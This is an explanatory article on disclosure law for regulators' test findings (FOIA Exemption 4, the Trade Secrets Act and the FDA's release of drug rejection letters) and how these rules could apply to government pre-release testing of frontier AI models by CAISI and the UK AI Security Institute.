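# How drug, aviation and bank regulators disclose test findings, and which of their rules could apply to frontier AI

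## Government testing of AI models and the law on publishing test findings

A frontier AI model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI systems of its day. Companies that build these models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, often let a government laboratory test a new one before release, mainly for abilities relevant to national security, such as breaking into computer networks. The laboratory's findings are its conclusions about what the model can do and how well its safeguards work. No American or British statute determines which of these findings the public will see.

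The tester and the developer may know something that the model's users, the developer's rivals and the legislators who might regulate both do not. The American testing body, CAISI, had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, including some of leading models that were still unreleased, according to *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, a notice from its parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology.

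Other regulators have much longer experience than AI testers with findings that a company might prefer to keep quiet. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews drug trials, aviation authorities examine new aircraft designs, and central banks run stress tests, which estimate how much each large bank would lose in a severe recession. The FDA and the aviation authorities also decide whether a product may be sold, and bank supervisors set the capital a bank must hold. AI testers working under voluntary agreements have no such powers, so any disclosure rule borrowed from these regulators has to work even though a developer can skip the test and release the model anyway.

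### Who tests, and on what terms

In the United States, AI models are tested by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small unit of the Commerce Department. It began partnerships with OpenAI and Anthropic in 2024, when it was called the AI Safety Institute. In May 2026 it signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. The two older partnerships continued on renegotiated terms, and a spokesperson quoted in Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* said they were now based on updated memoranda of understanding.

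Developers frequently give CAISI versions of their models with the safeguards reduced or removed, so that testers can measure what a model could do if someone defeated its protections. The agreements also allow testing in classified environments, and staff from other agencies may take part. These arrangements complicate publication, because a finding about a modified version describes a product that nobody can buy, and details of its performance might help an attacker.

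President Trump created a second voluntary channel on June 2, 2026, when he signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026). The director of the National Security Agency uses a classified benchmarking process to decide which models have strong enough cyber abilities to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can then give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before it goes to other "trusted partners", on terms that include nondisclosure requirements. The order expressly provides no authority for mandatory licensing or preclearance.

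Officials finished the detailed framework around the start of August and, as Fortune (2026) reported, did not plan to publish it. The nonprofit Protect Democracy sued to obtain it. *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026) presents the group's argument that the executive branch is in effect choosing which companies may release their products, without legislation authorizing it to do so. The text of the order does not give officials this power. It is harder to judge whether they exercise it informally, because outsiders cannot compare the secret framework with the order.

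CAISI also stopped publishing over the same months. In late June Senator Budd's office (2026) released a letter to two White House officials about reports that CAISI had been told to stop publishing its findings. Gizmodo, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that one of the two, National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, was among those who had given the instruction. It added that CAISI would probably continue to evaluate models internally. In August Representative Khanna (2026) asked the Commerce Department to justify the blocking of reports and the removal of documents about the testing agreements. By November the center had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence and had no permanent leader. It was still not publishing, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story.

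The same story put CAISI's budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), receives. UK AISI also depends on developers' consent, and to some extent on Washington's. The Trump administration had asked American developers not to share new models with the institute before release. It reversed that position in October 2026, according to a Telegraph report carried in The Straits Times, *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). It is hard to imagine a mere request putting a regulator's access in doubt for a drug application, as this one did for UK AISI.

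### The Freedom of Information Act and Exemption 4

The Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) gives anyone the right to request records from a US federal agency, which must release them unless one of nine exemptions applies. Even then, the agency must release any parts it can reasonably separate from the exempt material. In a lawsuit, it normally has to produce an index that describes each withheld document and gives the legal ground for withholding it.

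Exemption 4 is the most important one for company products. It protects trade secrets, as well as commercial or financial information that an agency obtained from a person (which includes a company) and that is privileged or confidential. For 45 years, most disputes were over whether information was "confidential". Under a test that the federal appeals court in Washington set in 1974, an agency defending a refusal usually had to show that release would probably cause the company substantial competitive harm.

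The Supreme Court discarded that test in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media*, decided on June 24, 2019. The Argus Leader, a South Dakota newspaper, had asked the Agriculture Department how much each grocery store took in through food stamps. The newspaper won in the lower courts, and a grocers' trade association appealed after the department chose not to. Justice Gorsuch wrote for a majority of six. The Congressional Research Service's *When Does the Government Have to Disclose Private Business Information* (2019) splits the holding into two conditions. Information is confidential at least when its owner customarily and actually keeps it private and gave it to the government under an assurance of privacy. By saying "at least", the Court left open whether the second condition is necessary.

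After the change, the argument depends less on what disclosure would do and more on how the company treats the information and what the government promised. AI developers easily meet the first condition for unreleased models, internal test results and the workings of their safeguards. The second depends on the testing agreement, which gives the government considerable control. Justice Department guidance issued after the decision directs agencies to consider whether they indicated, when they received the information, that they would make it public. If they did, the company generally cannot claim confidentiality. An agreement stating at the start that CAISI will publish a specified set of results would therefore weaken a later Exemption 4 claim over those results, while a blanket promise of secrecy would make such a claim almost certain to succeed.

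FOIA still requires some inquiry into harm. Since 2016, an agency may withhold a record only if it reasonably foresees that disclosure would harm an interest protected by an exemption, or if another law prohibits disclosure. Protect Democracy's *Combined FOIA Requests* (2026) invoked this rule to request the AI framework. In *Seife v. FDA* (2022), a case about a drug approval file, a federal appeals court in New York held that the relevant harm under Exemption 4 is to the commercial or financial interests of the company that supplied the information, so embarrassment to the agency would not qualify.

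None of this binds the UK AISI, which falls under Britain's own Freedom of Information Act. That act has separate exemptions for information given in confidence and for commercial interests. The commercial exemption does not apply when the public interest in disclosing the information outweighs the public interest in withholding it.

### The Trade Secrets Act

FOIA's exemptions allow an agency to withhold information but do not require it to. The Trade Secrets Act removes most of the discretion this would give CAISI to release a developer's confidential information in the public interest. The Act makes it a crime for a federal employee to disclose trade secrets or confidential business information without legal authorization, with penalties of a fine, up to a year in prison and loss of the job. Courts have read it to cover at least everything that Exemption 4 covers. Whether a passage in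 a test report falls under Exemption 4 therefore determines both whether the agency may withhold it and whether an official is forbidden to disclose it.

The government can disclose confidential test findings if a statute or properly issued regulation authorizes it, or if the company consents. A company can also lose confidentiality protection by making the information public itself. Morgan Lewis' *FDA's Evolving Complete Response Letter Disclosure Practices*, a law firm's note on drug regulation, notes that the FDA need not redact anything a company has already published in a press release or securities filing. The same logic should apply to a system card, the document in which a developer reports test results when it releases a model. Once a developer has described a government test there, it can hardly claim that the description is confidential.

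Companies also have procedural protection. A 1987 executive order requires agencies to notify a business before releasing material it has marked as confidential, and to let it object. If the agency decides to release the material anyway, the company can ask a court to stop the release, a right the Supreme Court recognized in *Chrysler Corp. v. Brown* (1979).

### When the agency writes the analysis itself

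Exemption 4 covers only information "obtained from a person", and federal agencies do not count as persons for this purpose. CAISI's staff chose the tasks, ran them and wrote up the results, so it is unclear whether the findings in the test report were obtained from the developer.

The clearest guidance comes from a banking case, *Bloomberg v. Board of Governors* (2010). After the 2008 financial crisis, Bloomberg asked the Federal Reserve for records of its emergency loans, including the borrowers' names and the amounts. The Fed argued that these were the banks' confidential information, but the appeals court in New York disagreed. It reasoned that the banks had supplied information in their applications, but the fact that the Fed had made a given loan did not exist until the Fed decided to make it, so the Fed had not obtained that fact from anyone. In an earlier case about government audits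 of hospitals, a trial court reasoned similarly that an audit contains analysis and does more than restate what the audited party handed over.

However, a company's figures stay protected when an agency official copies them into a memo. According to Morgan Lewis, the FDA has discretion to release its internal memos but still removes the trade secrets and confidential commercial information in them. Exemption 4 thus applies to each passage separately, and the test is roughly whether a reader could learn from the passage something the company supplied in confidence.

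Suppose CAISI runs an unreleased model on 50 hacking tasks and reports that it completed 31. (The numbers are invented.) The report also describes how the developer's safeguards work and repeats the developer's own earlier scores. Both came from the company, and Exemption 4 would very likely cover them. CAISI's score did not exist until it ran the test, which makes the score similar to the information about the Fed's loans. A developer would answer that the score reveals a property of its secret product, that CAISI could measure it only because the company lent the model in confidence, and that rivals would pay to know it. That argument is stronger before the model's release than after, when anyone with an account can run similar tasks. No court seems to have ruled on it for an AI model.

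The government has already read Exemption 4 broadly in a related dispute. On October 30, 2026, it answered Protect Democracy's lawsuit by withholding all 30 records it had found, 60 pages in total. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) lists 28 of them as messages from officials to AI companies identifying the trusted partners cleared for early access to a model. Although officials wrote these messages, they claimed Exemption 4 on the ground that the partners' names derived from customer lists the companies had submitted in confidence. Even if a court accepts that argument, it is weaker for a test score, which doesn't reveal anything the developer wrote down and submitted, as a partner list reveals some of a company's customers.

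The same response shows why Exemption 4 should not be given too much weight. For the 28 messages, the government also cited Exemption 1, which covers classified national security information, and Exemption 3, which covers material that another statute protects. It withheld the seven-page framework under those two exemptions and Exemption 5, which protects internal deliberation and legal advice, without citing Exemption 4. A finding from a classified test could therefore stay secret even if every court agreed that it belonged to the government. However, officials can choose to declassify a finding or waive the protection for their own deliberations, whereas they cannot waive a company's confidentiality on its behalf.

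### Release on request and proactive disclosure

Someone outside the government has to know enough to file a FOIA request, and then wait for a response. The statute ordinarily gives an agency 20 working days to respond, but in practice responses take far longer. The backlog of requests reached a record in the 2025 fiscal year, and even a simple request to the Department of Education took 171 days on average, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Pacing FOIA's Frontier*. Protect Democracy filed its request on August 7, sued within four weeks, and received a refusal 84 days after filing. The government's early access under the June order lasts at most 30 days, so a request filed on the day testing began would be very unlikely to produce anything before the model reached its first outside users.

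Proactive disclosure means that an agency publishes records without waiting for a request. FOIA requires this for a few kinds of record, such as final opinions in decided cases and documents that people have requested repeatedly. An agency may also publish other records unless the Trade Secrets Act or classification rules forbid it, as CAISI did with its evaluation of the Chinese company DeepSeek's models. Only proactive disclosure can get a finding to users while they are deciding whether to rely on a model.

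It is also the easier route to shut. When officials told CAISI to stop publishing, they did not have to cite an exemption or prepare an index, and no reader had a right to sue over reports that never appeared. A refused FOIA request at least leads to a judge, although the judge may side with the agency, as one did over the Boeing 737 MAX recertification papers. The older regimes mix the two routes in different proportions, and some have moved from one to the other. Five questions bring out how each of them works:

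1. What record exists? A regulator that turns down an application normally has to write down its reasons. A tester with no decision to make might produce a full report, or might just tell the developer by phone.
2. Who decides on release? It can be a legislature that has made publication compulsory, an agency using its discretion, a court, or the company.
3. When does the record come out? A finding published before a product goes on sale can change who buys it. One published five years later is mostly of use to historians and to other companies facing the same test.
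4. What does the agency remove first? Redacting a formula leaves a drug finding readable. Redacting the abilities of a model may leave nothing.
5. How can the company object? It may get advance notice and a chance to propose redactions, or the right to go to court. An AI developer can also decline to hand over its next model.

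## What drug companies disclosed when FDA rejection letters were secret

When the FDA decides that it cannot approve a drug application in its present form, it sends the sponsor (the company that applied) a complete response letter listing the deficiencies. Until 2025, the FDA did not publish these letters for drugs that were still unapproved, so the public depended on the sponsor's account. Similarly, a system card may be the only public account of a government test of an AI model. FDA researchers, who had access to the letters, have twice compared them with what companies announced. Their two papers are the best available measurement of what companies leave out when the regulator does not publish its findings.

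### How the secrecy rule worked

Section 314.430 of the FDA's regulations, in title 21 of the Code of Federal Regulations (2013), barred the agency from revealing that a drug application existed until it sent an approval letter, unless the application was already public knowledge. Even if the sponsor had announced the application, the FDA could not release its contents before approval. According to the law firm Ropes & Gray's note *FDA Commissioner Makary Promises Real Time Release of Complete Response Letters* (2025), the one exception was that the commissioner could release a summary of selected safety and effectiveness data so that the public could consider a specific pending issue. The FDA used this exception for meetings of its outside advisers.

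After the FDA approved a drug, it often posted the review file, including redacted versions of any earlier rejection letters. Outsiders could therefore read about the drug's problems years later. Rejection letters for drugs that were never approved stayed secret.

Sponsors could publish their own rejection letters at any time, because the rule did not bind them. In August 2019 Sarepta Therapeutics received a rejection and refused to release any of the text. Its chief executive said he imagined that the agency expected the letter to remain confidential. When Brennan (2019), in *Time for FDA to Release Complete Responses Letters*, asked the FDA about this, a spokesman said that applicants can release any correspondence they receive from the agency.

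Congress had not ordered the FDA to keep the letters secret. Jim Miller, a health policy researcher interviewed in *FDA Transparency* (Brennan, 2017), said the agency could rewrite its own regulation to release at least parts of them.

### Rejection letters compared with press releases

Lurie, Chahal and colleagues (2015), in *Comparison of content of FDA letters not approving applications for new drugs*, studied 61 letters that the FDA's drug center sent between August 11, 2008 and June 27, 2013. They used only the first letter on each application, but counted both letters if a company received separate ones about two uses of the same drug. They looked for matching press releases on company websites and through search engines, and searched listed companies' filings with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC).

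They then split each letter and each press release into separate statements, sorted into seven domains such as safety and efficacy. The 61 letters yielded 687 statements, or about 11 each. A statement in a letter counted as matched if the press release covered the same issue. Suppose the FDA objected to the size of a trial, liver injuries among the patients and contamination at the factory, and the company mentioned only the contamination. One of the three statements would then count as matched.

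| What the FDA told the company | Number | Matched in a press release | Share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All statements | 687 statements | 93 | 14% |
| Efficacy | 191 statements | 30 | 16% |
| Safety | 150 statements | 22 | 15% |
| Everything else (by subtraction) | 346 statements | 41 | 12% |
| A new clinical trial is needed | 32 letters | 19 | 59% |
| Treated patients died at a higher rate | 7 letters | 1 | 14% |

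Sponsors issued no press release for 11 of the letters (18%). For another 13, the press release matched nothing in the letter. The paper reports these 13 as 21% of all 61 letters; they are 26% of the 50 letters that led to a press release. So for 24 of the 61 rejections, the public could not learn any of the FDA's reasons from a press release. An editor at The BMJ noted in *The many problems of the research enterprise* (2015) that no sponsor published its letter.

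The FDA cited safety or efficacy deficiencies in 87% of these rejection letters, and both in 29 letters.

Companies disclosed the FDA's requests for a new trial much more often than anything else in the table. Clinical Informatics News' *The Confidential Reasons Drugs Are Rejected by the FDA* (2015) suggested that this was because a request for another trial lets a company say it has a clear path forward. A higher death rate is much harder to present that way. The researchers did not name the drugs, so readers of the paper could not find out for which six of the seven drugs the companies had not mentioned the deaths.

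### Incomplete is different from inaccurate

Peter Lurie, then an FDA associate commissioner, told Managed Healthcare Executive that what the companies disclosed was "typically accurate", but that they generally gave an incomplete list of the FDA's reasons (*Pharma needs to be more upfront about FDA drug rejections*, 2015). He added that only a minority of the press releases made clear that the company could not start selling the drug.

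Later accounts of the study have been less precise. In a July 2025 press release about its new policy of publishing the letters, the FDA cited the study and wrote that sponsors "often misrepresent" its reasons for rejecting drugs, a stronger charge than Lurie made. Bloomberg (2025) reported that fewer than 17% of press releases accurately matched the agency's statements on safety and efficacy. But the study's figures of 15% and 16% are the percentages of FDA statements that companies mentioned, and they don't measure how many press releases were accurate.

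Applied Clinical Trials' *FDA Pauses Real-Time Release of Drug Rejection Letters* (2026) makes a different mistake by attributing the study's results on deaths, new trials and combined safety and efficacy problems to the 200 or more letters that the FDA published in July 2025. Those letters date from 2020 to 2024, but the results come from the 61 letters in Lurie's study, the last of which the FDA sent in 2013.

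A press release can be accurate in every sentence and still leave a false impression. If a company announces that the FDA wants another trial but omits that more of the treated patients died, an investor may reasonably conclude that the drug only needs more time and money. Lurie and colleagues compared documents and did not ask doctors, patients or investors what they had understood or done as a result, so they did not measure how often press releases misled people.

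*Chipping Away at FOIA Exemptions*, by two industry lawyers (Karst and Torrente, 2015), raises the more basic objection that the study does not show how many of the FDA's 687 statements were material, meaning important enough that an investor would want to know. The study counts a request to reword the label the same as a fatal side effect, so a company could omit most of a letter without omitting much of importance. This is a good reason not to rely heavily on the 14% figure. The objection applies less to the result on deaths, which are material on any reasonable view, although that result comes from only seven letters.

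The lawyers also complained that the study did not report how many of the companies had to file with the SEC. But the filings seem to have added little, since including them raised the number of matched statements only from 93 to 101, according to *Reasons for FDA Drug Rejections Hidden from Investors and Public*, a law firm's blog post.

Two further limits are harder to get around. The authors worked for an agency that had already proposed publishing the letters, and while the letters were secret nobody outside could check the coding. The study also had no comparison group. It shows what companies omitted under secrecy, but not what the same companies would have written had they known that the FDA would publish the letter. (Analysts have since told BioSpace's *FDA's CRL transparency policy is boosting biopharma accountability* that companies became more forthcoming once publication began.)

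### Applications the FDA refused to review

Companies disclosed even less about rejections that come before review. Within 60 days of receiving an application, the FDA checks whether it is complete enough to review and, if not, sends a refuse-to-file letter. *Contents of US Food and Drug Administration Refuse-to-File Letters* (Chahal, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2021) examined all 103 such letters that the FDA's drug center sent from 2008 to 2017 about new drug applications and new uses of approved drugs. The refusals affected 98 of 2,475 applications, or 4%.

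Two investigators coded the letters independently and agreed 91% of the time. They counted 644 reasons for refusal, of which 84.5% were scientific and the rest organizational or legal. They then searched press releases and SEC filings, and accepted even a general or partial mention as disclosure.

By that generous standard, companies disclosed the existence of 16 of the 103 letters (16%) and 35 of the 644 reasons (5%). They disclosed 11 of the 196 reasons concerning safety and efficacy. Again, no company released a full letter.

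The differences between companies suggest what was driving disclosure:

- Companies with shares traded in the United States disclosed 14 of their 42 letters. Privately held companies disclosed one of 35, and that company was preparing to sell shares to the public.
- Companies with more than 1,250 employees disclosed 2 of 235 reasons, against 33 of 408 for smaller ones.

Securities law is the most likely explanation. A listed company must tell investors about events that matter to its value, and one refused application matters far more to a small firm with a single drug than to a large one with dozens. This supports Karst and Torrente's view that companies disclose what is material, though here that means material to shareholders. Doctors and patients have the same interest in a drug's safety no matter who owns the company.

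Companies that announced a refusal did so within a median of five days. The FDA posted redacted letters for 29 of the 38 applications it later approved, a median of 34 months after sending them. By July 2019, 66 of the 103 letters had not become public in any form. Thirty-seven of the 98 applications had still not advanced, typically about six years after the refusal, and under the old rule the FDA could not have published their letters at any point.

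Other companies might have learned from the rejection letters if they had been public. In 27 letters, the FDA noted that the applicant had ignored advice the agency gave it before it applied, most often about the design of clinical trials.

### The case for secrecy

Sponsors argued that publishing the letters would help their competitors. Karst and Torrente pointed out that companies already used the public registry of clinical trials to see what rivals were testing, and expected companies to use rejection letters the same way. They also called the confidentiality of the FDA's dealings with a company over an unapproved product a basic tenet of drug development. The concern about competitors was greatest for private companies, according to National Law Review's *FDA Transparency Initiative*, and in Chahal's data these companies disclosed almost nothing. A sponsor that planned to fix the problems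 and reapply could also consider publication premature.

*FDA Researchers Make Case for More Transparency When Drugs are Rejected* (Gaffney, 2015) describes the industry's legal argument that rejection letters contained confidential commercial information, so the FDA would break the law by releasing them without each sponsor's permission. The argument had some force because the Trade Secrets Act carries criminal penalties.

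Miller thought the risk was small because a letter would rarely contain a trade secret in the narrow sense of the federal drug statute. This answers only part of the objection, because confidential commercial information is a broader category than trade secrets, and the FDA had long included a great deal in it.

The critics of secrecy had a better reply on competition. Researchers from Yale, Harvard and Johns Hopkins argued in 2017 that patents and data exclusivity (a period in which rivals cannot rely on the sponsor's trial data) still protect a new drug after a rejection. The European Medicines Agency also already published its reasons for refusing drugs, and some American companies were subject to that policy. If publication seriously harmed their ability to compete, they should have been able to cite European examples.

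### The 2010 proposal and why it lapsed

The FDA had tried to change the rule well before either study appeared. In May 2010, a task force under Joshua Sharfstein, the agency's second-ranking official, issued 21 draft proposals on transparency. Under Proposal 13, the FDA would announce and publish each refuse-to-file or complete response letter when it sent the letter to the company. The proposal covered applications for new drugs and biological products, and for new uses of existing ones.

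The task force expected disclosure to let patients learn whether and when a treatment might become available, doctors learn about unapproved uses of drugs they could already prescribe, and investors direct research money to projects more likely to succeed. It also worried that sponsors were describing the FDA's reasoning incompletely, and Lurie's figures later confirmed this.

It left out letters about generic drugs, label changes and manufacturing changes. Ropes & Gray explains that letters about manufacturing changes contained so many trade secrets that little would remain after redaction.

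The initiative's director warned that some of the proposals would need extensive resources or changes to regulations or statutes (Food Safety News, *Open Up FDA Unveils Draft Proposals on Transparency*, 2010). Sidney Wolfe of the consumer group Public Citizen, usually one of the FDA's toughest critics, told the Associated Press that the agency would need more time and money to redact thousands of documents (*FDA may disclose more details on drug, food safety*, 2010). Eleven years later, Chahal and colleagues noted that the FDA had still not implemented the proposal on refuse-to-file letters.

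Gaffney's account emphasizes industry's legal objection. Scott Gottlieb, FDA commissioner from 2017 to 2019, gave a different explanation. Before the Senate confirmed him, he supported publishing redacted letters, according to BioCentury's *Ahead of vote, Gottlieb advocates for public CRLs*. In office, he looked for a "manageable" subset to release, such as letters about safety, as Pink Sheet's *Complete Response Letters* reported. He eventually gave up. In August 2019, after leaving the agency, he wrote that redacting the letters would take a lot of staff, including medical reviewers whose time was scarce, and that industry's objections had never been the issue. He wanted a public health reason to use that staff time, beyond helping investors.

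Gottlieb was describing his own term, so his account doesn't establish what happened to the proposal in the years after 2010. The two explanations also overlap. Redaction takes expert time because the law protects what companies submit, and the more a company can claim as confidential, the longer a reviewer has to spend on each page. It is unclear how large the burden would have been. The 61 first letters in Lurie's study average about one a month, which seems manageable, but repeat letters and letters about other kinds of application would add to the work.

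Gottlieb also considered having the FDA publish a short summary of each letter instead of the letter itself. That would avoid much of the redaction, but he expected the agency to hesitate because it would need a standard template and would take the blame for anything it left out. The European regulator had accepted that risk and explained its refusals to the public in question-and-answer form.

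## The FDA's publication of rejection letters since 2025

The FDA began publishing complete response letters in bulk fifteen years after its task force proposed the idea. It did not first change the regulation that kept letters about unapproved drugs secret, and it did not ask for public comment. By the end of 2026, a drug company had challenged the policy as illegal, and the FDA appeared to have paused it for a second time.

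### Two batches of letters and a promise

On July 10, 2025, the FDA published more than 200 rejection letters on openFDA, its public database, all for drugs and biological products it had since approved. Marty Makary, the commissioner at the time, said developers had been playing a "guessing game" with the agency. Wicks and Butler (2025), in *Radical Transparency or Radical Redundancy*, pointed out that the vast majority of the letters were already in the approval files on the FDA's website. The release let readers search the letters in one place but gave them little new information.

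In September 2025, the FDA broke with its old practice by releasing a second batch of 89 letters, sent since 2024, about applications that were still pending or that companies had withdrawn. It also promised to publish new letters promptly after sending them and to release batches of older letters about abandoned applications. Many of the 89 letters were heavily redacted or dealt with rejections that were already public, according to BioSpace's *FDA Drops Another Cache of Heavily Redacted Rejection Letters*.

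The letters the FDA promised to publish are fairly common. RAPS's *FDA publishes 200 complete response letters in transparency effort* cites an analysis by the consultancy Avalere Health that found 37% of drugs and biological products received one in the FDA's 2018–2022 funding cycle. Many companies fix the problem and win approval later, as those in the July batch did.

### The petition and the pauses

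On April 20, 2026, the law firm Covington & Burling filed a citizen petition, a formal request that anyone can make for the FDA to do something or stop doing it. Covington filed it for a drug company it did not name. It mainly asked the FDA to warn a company before publishing its letter and let it object, but it also argued that the releases were unlawful and that the FDA should stop them immediately.

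The FDA did stop publishing the letters, but it did not confirm this until July, when a spokesperson for its parent department told Fierce Biotech that the agency had "temporarily paused" publication in April. The last letter in the database at that point was for a drug the FDA had rejected on April 22, two days after the petition.

The FDA resumed publication on July 10, days after confirming the pause. It posted 14 more letters by Fierce Biotech's count, or 16 according to BioCentury's *FDA resumes CRL releases, citing ‘commitment to transparency’* (2026). The oldest was dated April 23, eleven weeks earlier. BioSpace's *FDA posts new rejection letters days after confirming pause* reported that the newest was a day old, which shows that the agency could redact and publish a letter within about a day.

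On October 2 the FDA listed rejection letters first in its plan for the coming year, *Transparency Makes Modern Regulatory Science Stronger* (2026), and said it was committed to being as forthcoming as possible about the scientific basis of its decisions. On November 12, Liu (2026) reported in *FDA appears to pause controversial speedy review program, complete response letter disclosures* that the releases seemed to have stopped again. Both the releases and the speedy review program were projects of Makary, the release policy's most prominent supporter, who had left the FDA in May.

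### Where the rule, the request to Congress and the petition stand

The FDA has sought a firmer legal basis in two ways. The first is a new regulation. In July 2026 the administration's list of planned rules included one to "clarify and expand the discretion" of the commissioner to release the letters, with a proposal due in October. The rule would end the presumption that the existence of an application is confidential commercial information (Eglovitch, 2026, *FDA plans rules to rein in drug ads*). The FDA would still redact trade secrets, confidential commercial information and personal details.

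There was no sign of the proposal by early December. Agencies often miss these target dates, sometimes by years. Even after publishing a proposal, the FDA would normally have to take comments on it before issuing a final rule.

The second route is legislation. The FDA's budget request for 2027 asked Congress for explicit authority to release letters about unapproved products, according to Mintz's *FDA Flux* (2026). The agency published the request on April 3, more than two weeks before the petition, so it cannot have been reacting to the petition. Amanda Conti, a regulatory analyst, suggested that the FDA may have worried that it lacked the authority for what it was already doing. Congress does not appear to have acted on the request. The law that lets the FDA collect fees from drug companies must be renewed by the end of September 2027. Josh Morrison, president of the advocacy group 1Day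 Sooner, predicted in *An Incomplete Response*, a late October column in Life Science Leader, that the letters would be a point of contention in the renewal.

The FDA had 180 days to respond to the petition, which put the deadline at October 17, according to Pharmaceutical Executive (2026). FDA rules allow the agency to meet such a deadline with an interim reply, and it is known for being slow to give a full one. Eleven days after the deadline, Morrison still treated the legal status of the letters as unsettled.

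### What a published letter shows

A published letter names the company and gives the FDA's reasons for refusing approval, often with advice on how to address them. The FDA decides by itself what to black out, which is difficult because its criticisms of an application are hard to separate from what the company told it.

One example is the letter to Lykos Therapeutics, which had applied to sell MDMA as part of a treatment for post-traumatic stress disorder. BioSpace thought it perhaps the most interesting letter of the September batch. Covington listed it among the letters in which the FDA had left material information unredacted, according to Fierce Pharma's *FDA citizen petition calls on agency to tighten up CRL disclosure practices*. The passages Covington objected to in such letters discuss flaws in trial design and endpoints, the outcomes that a trial measures. Anyone who wants to know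 why the FDA turned down a drug would look for these passages.

Covington also complained that the FDA had not redacted "substantive deficiency information" in almost half of the letters. Adam Kroetsch, who favors publication, observed in *Who Owns the FDA's Thinking?* that the agency tended to leave its own advice unredacted, particularly on the design of clinical trials. A letter could therefore be heavily redacted, as BioSpace described, and still reveal what the FDA thought of the main trial.

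The company's information is hard to separate from the FDA's judgment because one sentence can contain both. In a hypothetical letter, the FDA writes, "Your trial measured walking distance at 24 weeks, but a gain of 15 meters is too small to matter to patients." The endpoint and the result came from the company, while the judgment is the FDA's. If the agency removes the endpoint and the result, the reader learns only that something was too small to matter.

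A rejection letter also gives only the FDA's side. The September batch included the rejection of Capricor Therapeutics' cell therapy for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, a muscle-wasting disease. Capricor responded that the FDA had released the letter without warning and had misinterpreted its efficacy data. Outsiders could now read both positions, which is better than reading only the company's, but they would need the trial data to decide between them.

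### The legal objections

Covington counted 127 published letters for unapproved applications. By its count, the company had never disclosed that it had applied in at least 36 of these cases (28%), and the rejection had not been public in at least 61 (48%). The FDA's own regulations forbid the agency to reveal an unapproved application that the company has not disclosed.

These figures come from a law firm arguing for a client, but anyone can check them against the database. They also support the case for the FDA's policy. If companies kept quiet about nearly half of these rejections, the public would probably never have heard of many of them without it. This adds to the evidence from Lurie's study of press releases.

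The wider claims are about the contents of the letters and the way the FDA changed its policy. Dickos and Butler (2026), in *CRL Release Update*, summarize them:

- The releases violate FOIA and the Trade Secrets Act, because the letters contain confidential commercial information. Covington pointedly mentioned the criminal penalties.
- The FDA acted arbitrarily under the Administrative Procedure Act, the statute that governs how federal agencies make decisions. It did not acknowledge that it was changing its position, explain the change adequately, or consider that companies had relied on the old one.
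- Publishing a trade secret would amount to taking the company's property in breach of the Constitution. Covington did not accuse the FDA of having done this.

Dickos and Butler are sympathetic to most of this, but they argue that an agency has to obey its own regulations until it changes them, whatever the merits of the policy. Eva Temkin, a lawyer at Arnold & Porter, took the same view at an industry meeting in June, according to *Expert: FDA's real-time release of CRLs may violate law* (Eglovitch, 2026).

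The FDA's September 2025 announcement relied partly on an executive order telling agencies to release scientific information that substantially affects public policy or private decisions. The order is a weak answer to the complaint about the 36 hidden applications, because an executive order cannot override a statute and does not by itself repeal a regulation. The planned rule would be a much better answer, but it would not settle whether the FDA's criticisms of a trial are confidential, since the FDA would still have to redact whatever counts as confidential commercial information.

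Views differ on whether the FDA also needs a new statute. In March 2026 the consumer group CSPI (2026), which Lurie went on to lead after leaving the FDA, made 32 recommendations for transparency at the agency, including the release of rejection letters. It thought 14 would require new regulations and none definitely required a statutory change, although a clearer statute would help with 16.

### "Roadmap" or case law

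The FDA and Covington agree that the letters are useful to a company's rivals. The FDA gives this as a reason to publish them, since other developers can avoid the same mistakes. Covington used the same point to argue against publication, writing that a letter gives competitors "a detailed roadmap of how to avoid the cited deficiencies". Disclosure law exists partly to stop the government from giving a company's rivals that kind of help, so on this reasoning a letter that teaches other companies more is a worse violation.

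Kroetsch replied that the useful part of a letter is the FDA's thinking, which does not belong to the company. The FDA often declines to answer hypothetical questions about what evidence it would accept, calling them "review issues" to be decided when an application arrives. Its standards therefore develop through decisions on particular drugs, much as judges develop law through cases. Kroetsch argued that companies should be able to read this "case law" before they design a trial. When the letters are secret, a large company with decades of FDA correspondence knows far more of this case law than a new company does.

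Covington had anticipated this reply, arguing that the FDA's advice is "inextricably linked" to the confidential information in the application. Kroetsch conceded that this might be right. As a compromise, the FDA could publish general lessons without mentioning the drug. The agency already does so in its guidance documents, but Kroetsch finds them too broad to answer the questions that come up in developing a real drug.

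The *Bloomberg* decision on the Federal Reserve's emergency loans gives Kroetsch some support, because the FDA's judgment that a trial was inadequate did not exist until the FDA made it. But he needs more than that judgment to be public, because other companies can learn from it only if they know roughly what the rejected applicant did. That information has the best claim to protection.

The economic argument against publication is that competitors get for free what the applicant spent months and a great deal of money to learn, which could in theory discourage companies from trying something new. Kroetsch acknowledged that there is little research on the question, but thought a net loss of innovation unlikely because patents and data exclusivity would still protect the company. A company also seems unlikely to abandon a promising drug because rivals might one day read its rejection letter.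 Covington suggested, somewhat more plausibly, that bad publicity from a letter could deprive a struggling company of the support it needs to fix its application.

Kroetsch's best argument is that keeping rejection letters secret can expose more trial volunteers to risk for little benefit. Much of what Covington called "trial and error" consists of experiments on human volunteers, and a published letter could show a second company that its trial design would not satisfy the FDA. Kroetsch noted that companies raised similar objections about competition when the government set up its public registry of clinical trials, and that the interests of patients prevailed.

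Covington also warned that letters could mislead the public and raise unjustified concerns about a drug that the FDA later approves. This warning fits poorly with the roadmap argument. A letter might well be clear to a rival's scientists and confusing to a patient, but that would be a better reason to publish an explanation with it than to withhold it.

### What has changed for companies and investors

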